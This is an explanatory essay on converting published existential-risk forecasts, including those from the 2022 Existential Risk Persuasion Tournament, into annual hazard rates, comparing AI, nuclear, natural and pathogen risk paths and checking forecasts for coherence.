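# Hazard Rates Implied by Existential Risk Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

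## How a probability "by 2100" becomes a risk per year

An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and human extinction is the clearest example. Philosophers and scientists have estimated the probability of such risks since at least the 1990s, usually over a set period, such as a 19% chance of extinction before 2100 or a 1 in 6 chance of disaster in the next hundred years. To show the stakes, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes at the start of *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity is about two hundred thousand years old and that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more.

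The published figures cover different lengths of time, and often different events, so comparing them directly is misleading. Actuaries studying human deaths and engineers studying machine failures handle the same difficulty by converting their figures to hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened already. The same arithmetic works for forecasts of extinction, with the major limitation that one probability and one date give only an average rate.

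### Definitions and formulas

Every dated forecast has a horizon, the date by which the event must happen for the forecast to come true. The cumulative probability p(t) is the chance that the event happens between now and the horizon t. The survival probability S(t) = 1 − p(t) is the chance that it does not. The hazard rate h(t) is the probability per year of the event at time t, given that it has not happened before t. Because of this condition, the hazard of death is very high at age 100, even though few people die at that age because few reach it.

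Take a steady hazard of 1% a year. After one year the chance of survival is 99%. After two it is 99% of 99%, and after a century it is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, about 37%. With ever shorter steps, the product becomes an exponential:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Here H(t), the cumulative hazard, is the area under the curve of the hazard rate h from now to t. The formula holds whether or not h is constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply it to existential catastrophe in an economic model of technological progress. They call H "cumulative risk", which can be confusing because Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses the same phrase for p. Thorstad's formula for N periods with a risk r in each is 1 − (1 − r)^N, which can never exceed 1, whereas H can.

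Turning the exponential round gives the average hazard over T years:

average hazard = −ln(1 − p) / T

With two horizons, t₁ and t₂, a forecast contains more. The forward probability is the chance that the event happens between the two dates, given that it has not happened by t₁:

forward probability = (p₂ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

The interval hazard is the average hazard rate between the same two dates:

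interval hazard = ln(S₁ / S₂) / (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 puts the chance of some disaster at 5% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The forward probability for 2050 to 2100, which is the chance of disaster in that period if none has happened by 2050, is 10 points out of the remaining 95, or 10.5%. The average hazard is 0.21% a year up to 2050 and 0.22% a year after it. The cumulative probability triples mainly because it covers more years, while the yearly risk hardly changes.

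### When dividing by the number of years is good enough

A common shortcut is to divide the probability p by the number of years T, so 10% over a century becomes 0.1% a year. This is always too low because it ignores that the event can happen only if it has not already happened. For small probabilities, the shortfall as a share of the true rate is roughly p/2.

| Cumulative probability over 100 years | p/T, per year | Average hazard, per year | Shortfall |
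|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010% | 0.010% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.100% | 0.105% | 5% |
| 1 in 6 | 0.167% | 0.182% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.500% | 0.693% | 28% |
| 90% | 0.900% | 2.303% | 61% |

Dividing a probability by the number of years is accurate enough up to about 10%, given how rough these forecasts are. At 50% it is inaccurate, and it is most misleading in comparisons between periods. A forecast of 50% within fifty years and 75% within a hundred implies a constant hazard of 1.4% a year. Dividing the probability added in each half-century by fifty gives 1% a year for the first and 0.5% for the second, so the apparent fall in risk comes entirely from the method.

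The same error occurs in the other direction when someone multiplies a yearly rate by a hundred. A yearly risk of 0.35% compounds to 29.6% over a century, not 35%.

### Converting published estimates

The handiest collection of such figures is a public spreadsheet by Aird (2020), who compiled it in connection with work for the research group Convergence Analysis. For most of the estimates of total risk, Aird counts the years from the date of the estimate to its horizon, works out a yearly rate, and then projects that rate over a full century. Five of the entries, with the yearly rates recalculated by the formula above, look like this:

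| Estimate | Event | Years | Cumulative probability | Average hazard, per year | Same hazard over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | existential catastrophe | 100 | 1 in 6 | 0.18% | 16.7% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | extinction | 92 | 19% | 0.23% | 20.5% |
| Martin Rees, 2003 | end of present civilisation | 97 | 50% | 0.71% | 51.1% |
| John Leslie, 1996 | extinction | 500 | 30% | 0.07% | 6.9% |
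| Will MacAskill, 2019–20 | existential catastrophe | 80 | 1% | 0.01% | 1.25% |

Aird gives 0.19% a year for Ord, after rounding 1 in 6 up to 17%. The difference is unimportant. In a passage Aird quotes, Ord wrote that the purpose of the numbers is "to show the right order of magnitude".

The 19% comes from an informal poll at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100, and 19% was the median answer for extinction from all causes. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Rees, the Cambridge astronomer, gave civilisation odds of surviving the century that were "no better than fifty-fifty", which implies a risk of at least 0.71% a year.

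Ord also split the total by cause. The estimate for AI that does not share human values was about 1 in 10 over the century, or 0.105% a year. For nuclear war it was 1 in 1,000, or 0.001% a year, and for all natural causes together 1 in 10,000, or 0.0001% a year. Unlike the others, the natural figure is supported by humanity's long survival. In an interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord pointed out that Homo sapiens has lasted about 2,000 centuries. With a natural risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion, so the true rate must be far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural hazard below 1 in 870,000 a year, which is close to Ord's 1 in 10,000 per century.

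Published conversions are sometimes wrong, even though the formula is simple. An archived version of Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* converts Leslie's 30% over five centuries to "around 9% per century". The correct figure is 6.9%, and simply dividing by five gives 6%. An assumption can also be mistaken for an estimate. The 2007 *Stern Review* on the economics of climate change used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year as an upper-bound modelling assumption. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk*, a post on an online forum, correctly converts this to 9.5% over the next hundred years, but lists it among the sources for an overall estimate of about 10%. Aird left the number out of the spreadsheet because it was not meant as an estimate.

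### One time base

Sources give at least two time horizons for Ord's 1 in 6 estimate. In the University of Oxford's *We're all playing Russian roulette* (2020), Ord applies it to "the next hundred years", and Aird accordingly puts its end date at 2120. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord says "this century". *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) cites the figure as the risk "by 2100".

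Treating Ord's one-in-six risk over 100 years as a risk by 2100 raises the implied annual rate by a quarter. One in six over 100 years is 0.182% a year, while one in six over the 80 years from 2020 to 2100 is 0.228% a year. The second rate is almost exactly what the Oxford participants' 19% implies, so confusing the two periods would remove nearly all of the gap between the estimates. If Ord's hazard were steady at 0.182% a year, the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 would be 13.6%.

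Forecasts can be compared by recording when each was made and when its horizon ends, using the number of years between to convert the probability to a hazard rate, and then projecting every estimate over the same window. The start date also matters for phrases like "the 21st century". MacAskill's 1% estimate dates from 2019–20, when a fifth of the century had already passed without an existential catastrophe, so Aird spreads it over 80 years.

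A forecast for 2100 also needs adjusting as the years pass. The 2008 median still appears as "19% by 2100", but 18 of its 92 years have gone by without an extinction. If the hazard is constant, the forecast implies a 15.6% chance of extinction over the 74 years from 2026. If the participants expected most of the danger late in the century, the remaining risk is closer to 19%. They gave estimates only for 2100, so the survey can't show which pattern they expected.

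### Extinction, existential catastrophe and catastrophe

Changing the event can change a hazard rate much more than changing the dates. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (Stern, 2023) discusses Ord's estimate under a headline about extinction "this century", but its first paragraph correctly refers to "existential catastrophe" during "the next century", so both the event and the period differ.

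Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reproduces. Extinction is one example. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be another, even if it killed few people. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a further reason to distinguish extinction from existential catastrophe. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the disaster is dying out early. This distinction doesn't change the numbers for horizons as near as 2100, since any extinction by then would be early.

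The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from experts and skilled generalists in 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive. With today's population, that means over 800 million deaths. Baum's *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009) reports that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković use a far lower threshold, counting any event with roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

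Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so nobody's probability of extinction should exceed their probability of existential catastrophe. The 10% definition of catastrophe doesn't fit this ordering as neatly, because the bloodless tyranny is an existential catastrophe but falls below the 10% threshold. The rates for Ord, the Oxford conference and Rees therefore describe three different events, and their order is weak evidence of who was most worried. The eight estimates converted in Aird's spreadsheet have a mean of 0.22% a year and a median of 0.19%. Those averages mix all of these events, and Aird warns that the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

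In the Oxford survey, the same people estimated risks over the same horizon at three levels of severity. Their median estimates for nuclear war were 30% for at least a million dead, 10% for at least a billion and 1% for extinction. These convert to hazard rates of 0.39%, 0.11% and 0.011% a year, so the choice of event alone produces a 35-fold spread.

Extinction and existential catastrophe can each happen only once, since the loss must be permanent, but other catastrophes can recur. "The chance of a catastrophe by 2100" therefore means the chance of at least one, and the hazard rate derived from it is the rate for the first. Sandberg and Bostrom's participants gave a median of 60% that the biggest natural pandemic before 2100 would kill at least a million people, which converts to 1.0% a year for the first such pandemic. If these pandemics arrived independently at that steady rate, the expected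 number by 2100 would be about 0.9, higher than the 0.6 probability of at least one, because some futures would contain two or more.

The first event may also raise or lower the odds of the next. COVID-19 met the survey's million-death condition in 2020, and Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* puts its toll above 25 million. Whether it counts as a natural or engineered pandemic depends on its disputed origin. Another pandemic on that scale remains possible, and the 2008 figure doesn't give a rate for it. Vaccine makers now know they can deliver within a year, which Ord counts as a gain, but a population that has not yet recovered from one disaster is more vulnerable to a smaller one.

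### What a single date leaves open

A probability by 2100 fixes the area under the hazard curve up to 2100, but not the curve's shape. The three illustrative paths below use invented numbers. Each starts at the end of 2025 and reaches a cumulative probability of 1 in 6 by 2100.

| Path | Hazard per year, 2025–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 | Cumulative by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
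| Constant | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.24% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 16.7% |
| Early peak | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.065% | 4.9% | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| Late rise | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.34% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 16.7% |

In the years just after 2025, the hazard on the early-peak path is fifty times that on the late-rise path, yet a forecast for 2100 alone is consistent with either. In the essay *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Anders Sandberg, co-author of the Oxford survey, separates "state risks", which continue year after year, from "transition risks", which come from a dangerous step that humanity takes only once. A transition risk cuts the survival curve by a fixed proportion at a single moment. One such step with a 1 in 6 chance of disaster, in any year before 2100, would also produce the same average of 0.24% a year, though no single year would have that level of risk.

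So the average is not a forecast for any particular year, and Ord never offered it as one. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord expects the present level of risk to last a few centuries at most before it rises, humanity fails, or people act to reduce it. At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 40% chance of lasting five centuries and a 16% chance of lasting ten. Researchers seldom state their assumptions about timing so plainly. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims. Among those based on purely statistical arguments about humanity's place in history, they found that the results depend partly on whether the author spreads the risk evenly over time or concentrates it in peaks. Authors could show this by repeating the calculation under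 different assumptions, but they rarely do.

The path matters for planning even though survival to 2100 is equally likely on all three. A treaty or safety programme that takes 25 years to build would be ready before nearly all of the risk on the late-rise path, but only after most of it on the early-peak path, where more than four-fifths of the risk falls before 2050. Sandberg adds that cutting a continuing hazard early does more good than an equal cut later, because the cut applies for more years.

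The path also changes how long humanity can expect to last. The expected length of the future is the area under the survival curve, which equals one divided by the hazard rate if the hazard never changes. If each path keeps its 2050–2100 hazard for ever, the expected future is about 410 years on the constant path, 310 on the late-rise path and 1,350 on the early-peak path. Almost all of this difference arises after 2100, in years that the 1 in 6 does not cover. Thorstad (2022) finds the same sensitivity over a wider range of risks. If every century is equally valuable, a permanent risk of 20% per century makes the expected future worth four centuries like this one, while a risk of 0.1% makes it worth nearly a thousand.

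## The risk paths implied by the 2022 tournament

Forecasts for several dates rule out many of these paths, because each extra date fixes the area under the hazard curve up to that point. The best-known set comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants gave probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, for AI, nuclear weapons, natural causes and all causes together. Their answers imply that the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe hardly changes before 2050, while the yearly risk of extinction from AI starts close to zero and climbs. Superforecasters and AI experts disagree about whether the AI risk keeps climbing after 2050.

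### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, must have swapped the two counts, since her own table lists answers from 88 superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists who proved accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risk, climate or existential risk in general.

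Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their answers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged teams from the two groups and asked them to revise again. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words.

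The organisers paid participants for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Nobody can check a 2100 forecast for decades, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

Four months of argument did little to bring the groups together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. The tournament therefore produced at least two views of the future, one from each group, and the hazard rates have to be calculated separately for each.

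The institute reports each group's median forecast from the final stage. A median ignores how far the extreme answers lie from the middle, so an average of the same answers can imply a different risk path. Some groups were also small. About 30 AI experts answered the AI questions and 13 nuclear experts answered the nuclear ones, compared with 88 superforecasters on each set. According to the tournament's full report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common. The experts may therefore have been more worried than specialists in their fields generally.

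### Opinion as it stood in October 2022

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The results show what they thought then, and later events have already tested some of those views.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than domain experts. Across four AI benchmarks, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and domain experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Forecasters who expected AI capabilities too late probably also expected the danger from AI too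 late, if they think that danger follows capabilities.

The same review gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The most accurate individuals did not share a particular view of long-run risk, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts for 2100 were all close to zero.

### From three dates to three rates

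The three horizons divide the time from the end of the tournament to 2100 into three intervals, and the interval-hazard formula gives an average rate for each. Credit analysts use the same method to estimate when a company is likely to default. Suppose a firm's bond prices imply a 2% chance of default within two years and a 7% chance within five. The implied hazard is 1.0% a year for the first two years and 1.7% a year for the next three, so investors expect the firm's position to worsen. Analysts call this bootstrapping, because each longer bond builds on the rates already found from the shorter ones. Bond prices also include a premium for bearing risk, which forecasts don't, but traders profit by correcting inconsistent bond prices, and nobody does that for the XPT.

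Take the superforecasters' medians for extinction caused by AI, which are 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100.

| Step | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probability, p | 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 0.0038 |
| Survival probability, S = 1 − p | 0.999999 | 0.9997 | 0.9962 |
| Cumulative hazard, −ln S | 0.0000010 | 0.0003000 | 0.0038072 |
| Added since the previous date | 0.0000010 | 0.0002990 | 0.0035072 |
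| Years since the previous date | 8.17 | 20 | 50 |
| Average hazard per year | 0.00000012 | 0.0000150 | 0.0000701 |

Per 100,000 per year, a unit equal to 0.001% a year, these rates are 0.012, 1.5 and 7.0. Ord's 1 in 6 per century is 182 on the same scale.

Comparing the probabilities directly also tests whether the risk is constant, without logarithms. If a small annual risk is constant from October 2022, the probability by 2050 should be about 3.4 times the probability by 2030, and the probability by 2100 about 2.8 times the probability by 2050, because the probability grows roughly in proportion to the number of years. For AI extinction, the superforecasters' ratios are 300 and 13.

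The 8.17 years run from 31 October 2022 to the end of 2030. Hadshar quotes the AI extinction question as "by 2030/2050/2100", which could mean the start or the end of each year. The Forecasting Research Institute words the nuclear questions as "By the end of 2030?", and likewise for 2050 and 2100, so the end of the year is the natural reading for the others too. If participants understood the start of the year instead, the time to 2030 would be 7.17 years and every hazard up to 2030 would be 14% higher. The later intervals would still last 20 and 50 years, so their rates would stay the same. The change matters only for nearly flat paths. Superforecasters' hazard for nuclear catastrophe rises slightly after 2030, from 61 to 67 per 100,000, if the horizon is the end of the year, but falls slightly, from 70 to 67, if it is the start.

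Under the tournament's rules, a nuclear catastrophe counts only if the five-year period in which the deaths occur ends before the horizon. Deaths from a nuclear winter count, but only once they have happened. A war in December 2030 followed by famine in 2032 would therefore fall in the 2030–2050 interval. The rates describe when mass deaths reach the threshold, which may be later than the event that causes them.

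### The full set of implied hazards

Applying the calculation to the medians reported by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute gives the following rates. Natural causes are those that humans don't bring about, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

| Event | Forecasters | Median by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard to 2030, per 100,000 per year | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
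| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.01 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 2.4 | 54 | 39 |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 1.2 | 36 | 28 |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 43 | 239 | 153 |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear extinction | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% | 2.4 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
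| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 61 | 67 | 45 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 123 | 123 | 98 |
| Natural extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Natural catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Extinction, all causes | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 1.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
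| Catastrophe, all causes | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 104 | 154 | 111 |

Each rate is an average, so the hazard can still vary within its interval.

### Natural causes as a test of the method

Asteroids and supervolcanoes should be about as dangerous in 2090 as in 2025, so forecasts of natural extinction should imply a roughly constant annual risk. The rates implied by the superforecasters' medians are nearly constant, at 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06 per 100,000 a year, or about one chance in two million. That is roughly half of Ord's estimate for natural causes and below the upper bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same probability of natural extinction by 2100, about 0.004%. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger took this agreement as evidence that experts are not simply more worried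 about everything.

These tiny numbers call for some care. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT answers, notes that the question excluded natural pathogens, which would otherwise probably be a large part of natural risk. It also reports that between five and eight superforecasters answered exactly zero on each of four extinction questions. Nobody can be certain that an asteroid won't hit, so those people were presumably rounding. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

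The implied hazard from natural catastrophe doubles after 2030, from 0.3 to 0.6, and then edges up to 0.7, although nothing about asteroids or volcanoes changes in 2030. The path would be flat if the median forecast for 2030 were about 0.005% instead of 0.0026%. Forecasters can easily be off by that much when guessing at such small probabilities, so a factor of two between intervals is weak evidence of a real trend.

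### Nuclear weapons

Superforecasters' forecasts imply a nuclear catastrophe hazard of 61 per 100,000 a year until 2030, 67 from then until 2050 and 45 afterwards. Nuclear experts' forecasts imply 123, 123 and 98. The experts' hazard is about twice as high in every interval but changes over time in nearly the same way, so the two groups disagree mainly about the level of risk. Both expect the yearly risk to be lower in the second half of the century, by a third for the superforecasters and a fifth for the experts.

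One would expect a nearly flat path from people who start with a base rate, the frequency of an event in the past, because a base rate alone implies the same risk every year. The XPT teams argued about which base rate to use. The most common answer was zero, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not come near the 10% threshold. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that the choice could change the result by a factor of ten or more.

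Some of those who started from zero used the rule of three, by which n years without an event give 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. For 77 years the limit is 3.9% a year, more than 60 times the superforecasters' rate for nuclear catastrophe. The historical record alone is consistent with almost any figure in the table, so the forecasters also had to rely on judgement about near misses, escalation and nuclear winter.

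The tournament also asked about a smaller event, the use of a nuclear weapon that kills more than 1,000 people, by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. Together, the forecasts for these dates give separate hazard rates for the periods before and after the end of 2024. The catastrophe forecasts can't be split this way because their first horizon is 2030.

| Forecasters | Number answering | Nuclear use by end of 2024 | By end of 2030 | Hazard to end of 2024, per year | 2025–2030 |
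|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 37 | 1.5% | 4% | 0.70% | 0.43% |
| Nuclear experts | 4 | 2% | 4.5% | 0.93% | 0.43% |
| General existential-risk experts | 5 | 3.3% | 9% | 1.55% | 1.01% |
| Other experts | 12 | 2.1% | 6% | 0.98% | 0.68% |
| Public survey | 480 | 2% | 7% | 0.93% | 0.87% |

Every group expected the annual risk to be higher before the end of 2024 than after it. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the scenario teams mentioned most was Russia using a nuclear weapon after a defeat there. One team described a split between forecasters who spread the probability evenly over time and those who thought the period through 2024 was unusually dangerous. The medians fall between these two views. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war before the end of 2024, but this is little evidence either way, because an event with a probability of 1.5% usually doesn't happen.

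The horizon matters even more for the public, whom the institute surveyed in parallel with the tournament. The 478 college graduates surveyed gave medians of 4%, 6% and 10% for nuclear catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. These imply a hazard of about 500 per 100,000 a year until 2030, which then falls by four-fifths to 105, and to 87 after 2050. Their medians for extinction were 1%, 1% and 2%, which imply zero risk between 2030 and 2050. People probably picked a small whole number for each date without thinking about the years between.

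The hazard of nuclear extinction rises from 0.12 to 1.3 per 100,000 a year for superforecasters and from 2.4 to 8.6 for nuclear experts, while the hazard of nuclear catastrophe is flat or falling. Dividing the extinction hazard by the catastrophe hazard gives a rough idea of how often a nuclear catastrophe would lead to extinction. That share rises from about 1 in 500 before 2030 to 1 in 35 after 2050 for superforecasters, and from 1 in 50 to 1 in 11 for nuclear experts.

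I see little reason for nuclear wars to become so much more lethal. Teams that doubted extinction expected people to survive in the Southern Hemisphere, the Arctic and remote Pacific islands, and people will still live in those places after 2050. Much larger arsenals could make wars more lethal, and the superforecasters did expect more warheads than the experts did. But I find no argument in the summaries that would explain a fourteenfold increase, so the rise probably comes partly from the difficulty of choosing between 0.001% and 0.01%.

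In the later study *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and 41 superforecasters gave 1%. The XPT superforecasters' path implies a chance of about 1.5% that a nuclear catastrophe will kill more than 800 million people by the end of 2045. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the smaller disaster should be more likely, yet the later superforecasters gave it a lower probability. Although the two panels had different members and worked at different times, this suggests that the uncertainty in the superforecasters' rate for nuclear catastrophe is larger than the rate's gradual change along the path.

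### AI

The superforecasters' hazard for AI extinction rises from 0.01 per 100,000 a year before 2030 to 1.5 between 2030 and 2050 and 7.0 between 2050 and 2100. More than nine-tenths of the probability they assign to AI extinction by 2100 falls after 2050. A constant yearly risk that added up to their 0.38% by 2100 would give 0.04% by 2030, which is 400 times their forecast.

Their view of AI progress accounts for much of this. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. One of the two main questions in the teams' arguments about AI risk was whether such AI would arrive in time. Sceptics said that scaling up existing methods would not be enough and that AI researchers had a poor record of predicting their own field. Others pointed to progress that had come faster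 than forecast. Someone who thinks only advanced AI could kill everyone, and expects it around 2060, will put almost no risk before 2030 and most of it after 2050.

The hazard of AI catastrophe follows a different path. In the superforecasters' estimates, it rises thirtyfold after 2030, from 1.2 to 36, and then falls to 28 after 2050. Extinction therefore accounts for a growing share of the catastrophes, roughly 1 in 24 between 2030 and 2050 and 1 in 4 after 2050. These shares are approximate because an extinction after 2050 could follow a catastrophe before 2050. The AI experts' estimates imply a share close to 1 in 4 in both periods.

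Teams that doubted extinction argued that reaching everyone would be hard. The question counted only a population below 5,000 as extinction, and one team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, whom an AI would have little reason to hunt down. Others replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has yet thought of. Superforecasters' forecasts are consistent with this reply becoming stronger as AI improves, though the summaries of their arguments don't link it to particular decades.

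AI experts put the hazard of extinction at 2.4 per 100,000 a year until 2030, 54 between 2030 and 2050, and 39 after that. Their hazard of catastrophe is 43, 239 and 153 over the same periods, so it also peaks between 2030 and 2050. Most published comparisons use only the probabilities of extinction by 2100, which are 3% for the experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, a ratio of about eight. The experts' extinction hazard is about 200 times the superforecasters' before 2030, 36 times between 2030 and 2050, and between five and six times after 2050.

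After 2050 the superforecasters' hazard of extinction rises almost fivefold, while the experts' falls by 29%. One reading is that both groups expect the most dangerous period to come when advanced AI arrives, but the superforecasters expect that later than the experts, whose median date is before 2050.

The evidence that the experts' hazard falls is weak, though. If their median for 2100 had been 4% instead of 3%, the hazard after 2050 would have been 60, and the path would have risen throughout. The median comes from 29 people, and forecasters tend to choose round numbers. The evidence that the superforecasters' hazard rises is much stronger. The rise would have disappeared only if their median for 2100 had been about 0.10%, roughly a quarter of what it was.

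As a partial check, the institute also reported results for the fifth of each group that best predicted other participants' answers, 16 superforecasters and 5 AI experts. Their hazards for AI extinction are lower than the full groups' but have similar shapes, at 0.01, 0.10 and 1.7 for the superforecasters and 0.04, 4.0 and 3.2 for the experts. For AI catastrophe, however, the five experts' hazard goes from 3.7 to 24 to 51, rising after 2050 while the full group's falls, though the median of five answers is one person's answer.

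A pattern in the large table is also a reason to be suspicious of any change in direction after 2050. The hazard rises after 2050 in every row where the median for 2100 is 0.55% or less, and falls, if only slightly, in every row where it is 1% or more. The pattern holds for causes as different as AI, nuclear war and asteroids. Perhaps people increase a tiny probability by multiplying it, but hesitate to do the same with one that already looks large. If so, superforecasters and AI experts disagree about whether the hazard rises or falls partly because they disagree about how large the risk is. The best predictors among the participants break the pattern in places, so it is only a tendency and can't explain everything.

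### All causes together, and the missing path for pathogens

For extinction from any cause, the superforecasters' hazard rises twelvefold after 2030, from 1.2 to 14.5 per 100,000 a year, and then stays about level after 2050, at 14.1. Participants forecast this total separately, so it need not equal the sum of the individual causes. Since the AI hazard rises almost fivefold after 2050, the level total implies that the hazard from all other causes falls by nearly half. The hazard for catastrophe from any cause rises and falls more gently, from 104 to 154 and then to 111. Nuclear weapons account for more than half of it until 2030 and about two-fifths afterwards.

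The Forecasting Research Institute's headline totals for the experts as a whole are a 20% risk of catastrophe and a 6% risk of extinction by 2100. These convert to average risks of 285 and 79 per 100,000 a year, compared with 121 and 13 for the superforecasters.

There is no risk path for pathogens because forecasters were asked only about 2100. The institute's funders worried that open discussion could spread dangerous information, so the organisers left catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about them in surveys instead. Hadshar reports superforecaster medians for catastrophe of 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 1% from natural ones. These sum to 1.8%, an average of 23 per 100,000 a year, close to the 28 for AI catastrophe over the same period. For extinction, the sum is 0.012%, or 0.15 per 100,000 a year.

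According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. The superforecasters had given a figure about ten times higher before the tournament, so the average hazard implied by their forecasts fell about tenfold within months. Only seven biorisk experts completed the later survey, compared with 14 for the earlier one. The main tournament included a question about a pathogen that kills more than 1% of the population, but the threshold for a catastrophe is 10%, so the answers can't replace the forecasts for the missing dates.

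A single forecast for 2100 doesn't show how the risk is spread over time, which is especially hard to guess for pathogens. Natural pandemics might plausibly arrive at a steady rate, in which case the 1% risk works out to about 13 in 100,000 each year to 2100. The risk from engineered pandemics depends on how quickly the technology spreads and defences improve, so the 0.8% could be concentrated in almost any part of the 78 years.

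## Rules that forecasts for several dates must obey, and where they break them

Calculating hazard rates from forecasts for several dates requires assuming that the probabilities describe one consistent view of the future, which must follow certain rules of probability. Forecasts that break a rule are incoherent, and the hazard rates derived from them can be meaningless. Anyone can check forecasts against these rules today, but forecasts that pass every check can still be badly wrong.

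### The rules

The chance that something happens by a given date can't fall as the date gets later, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A forecaster who gives extinction 3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 breaks this rule. The survival probability would rise from 97% to 98%, and the interval-hazard formula would give an impossible rate of −0.05% a year.

An event also can't be likelier than a milder event that always comes with it, so a forecast of 2% for extinction and 1% for catastrophe is incoherent. This rule applies to the 2022 tournament (the XPT) for every horizon up to 2100, because extinction as the XPT defines it would also meet its definition of catastrophe. For the population to fall from eight billion to 5,000 by 2100, it would have to shrink by an average of about 17% a year, so more than 10% of people would have to die within some five-year period.

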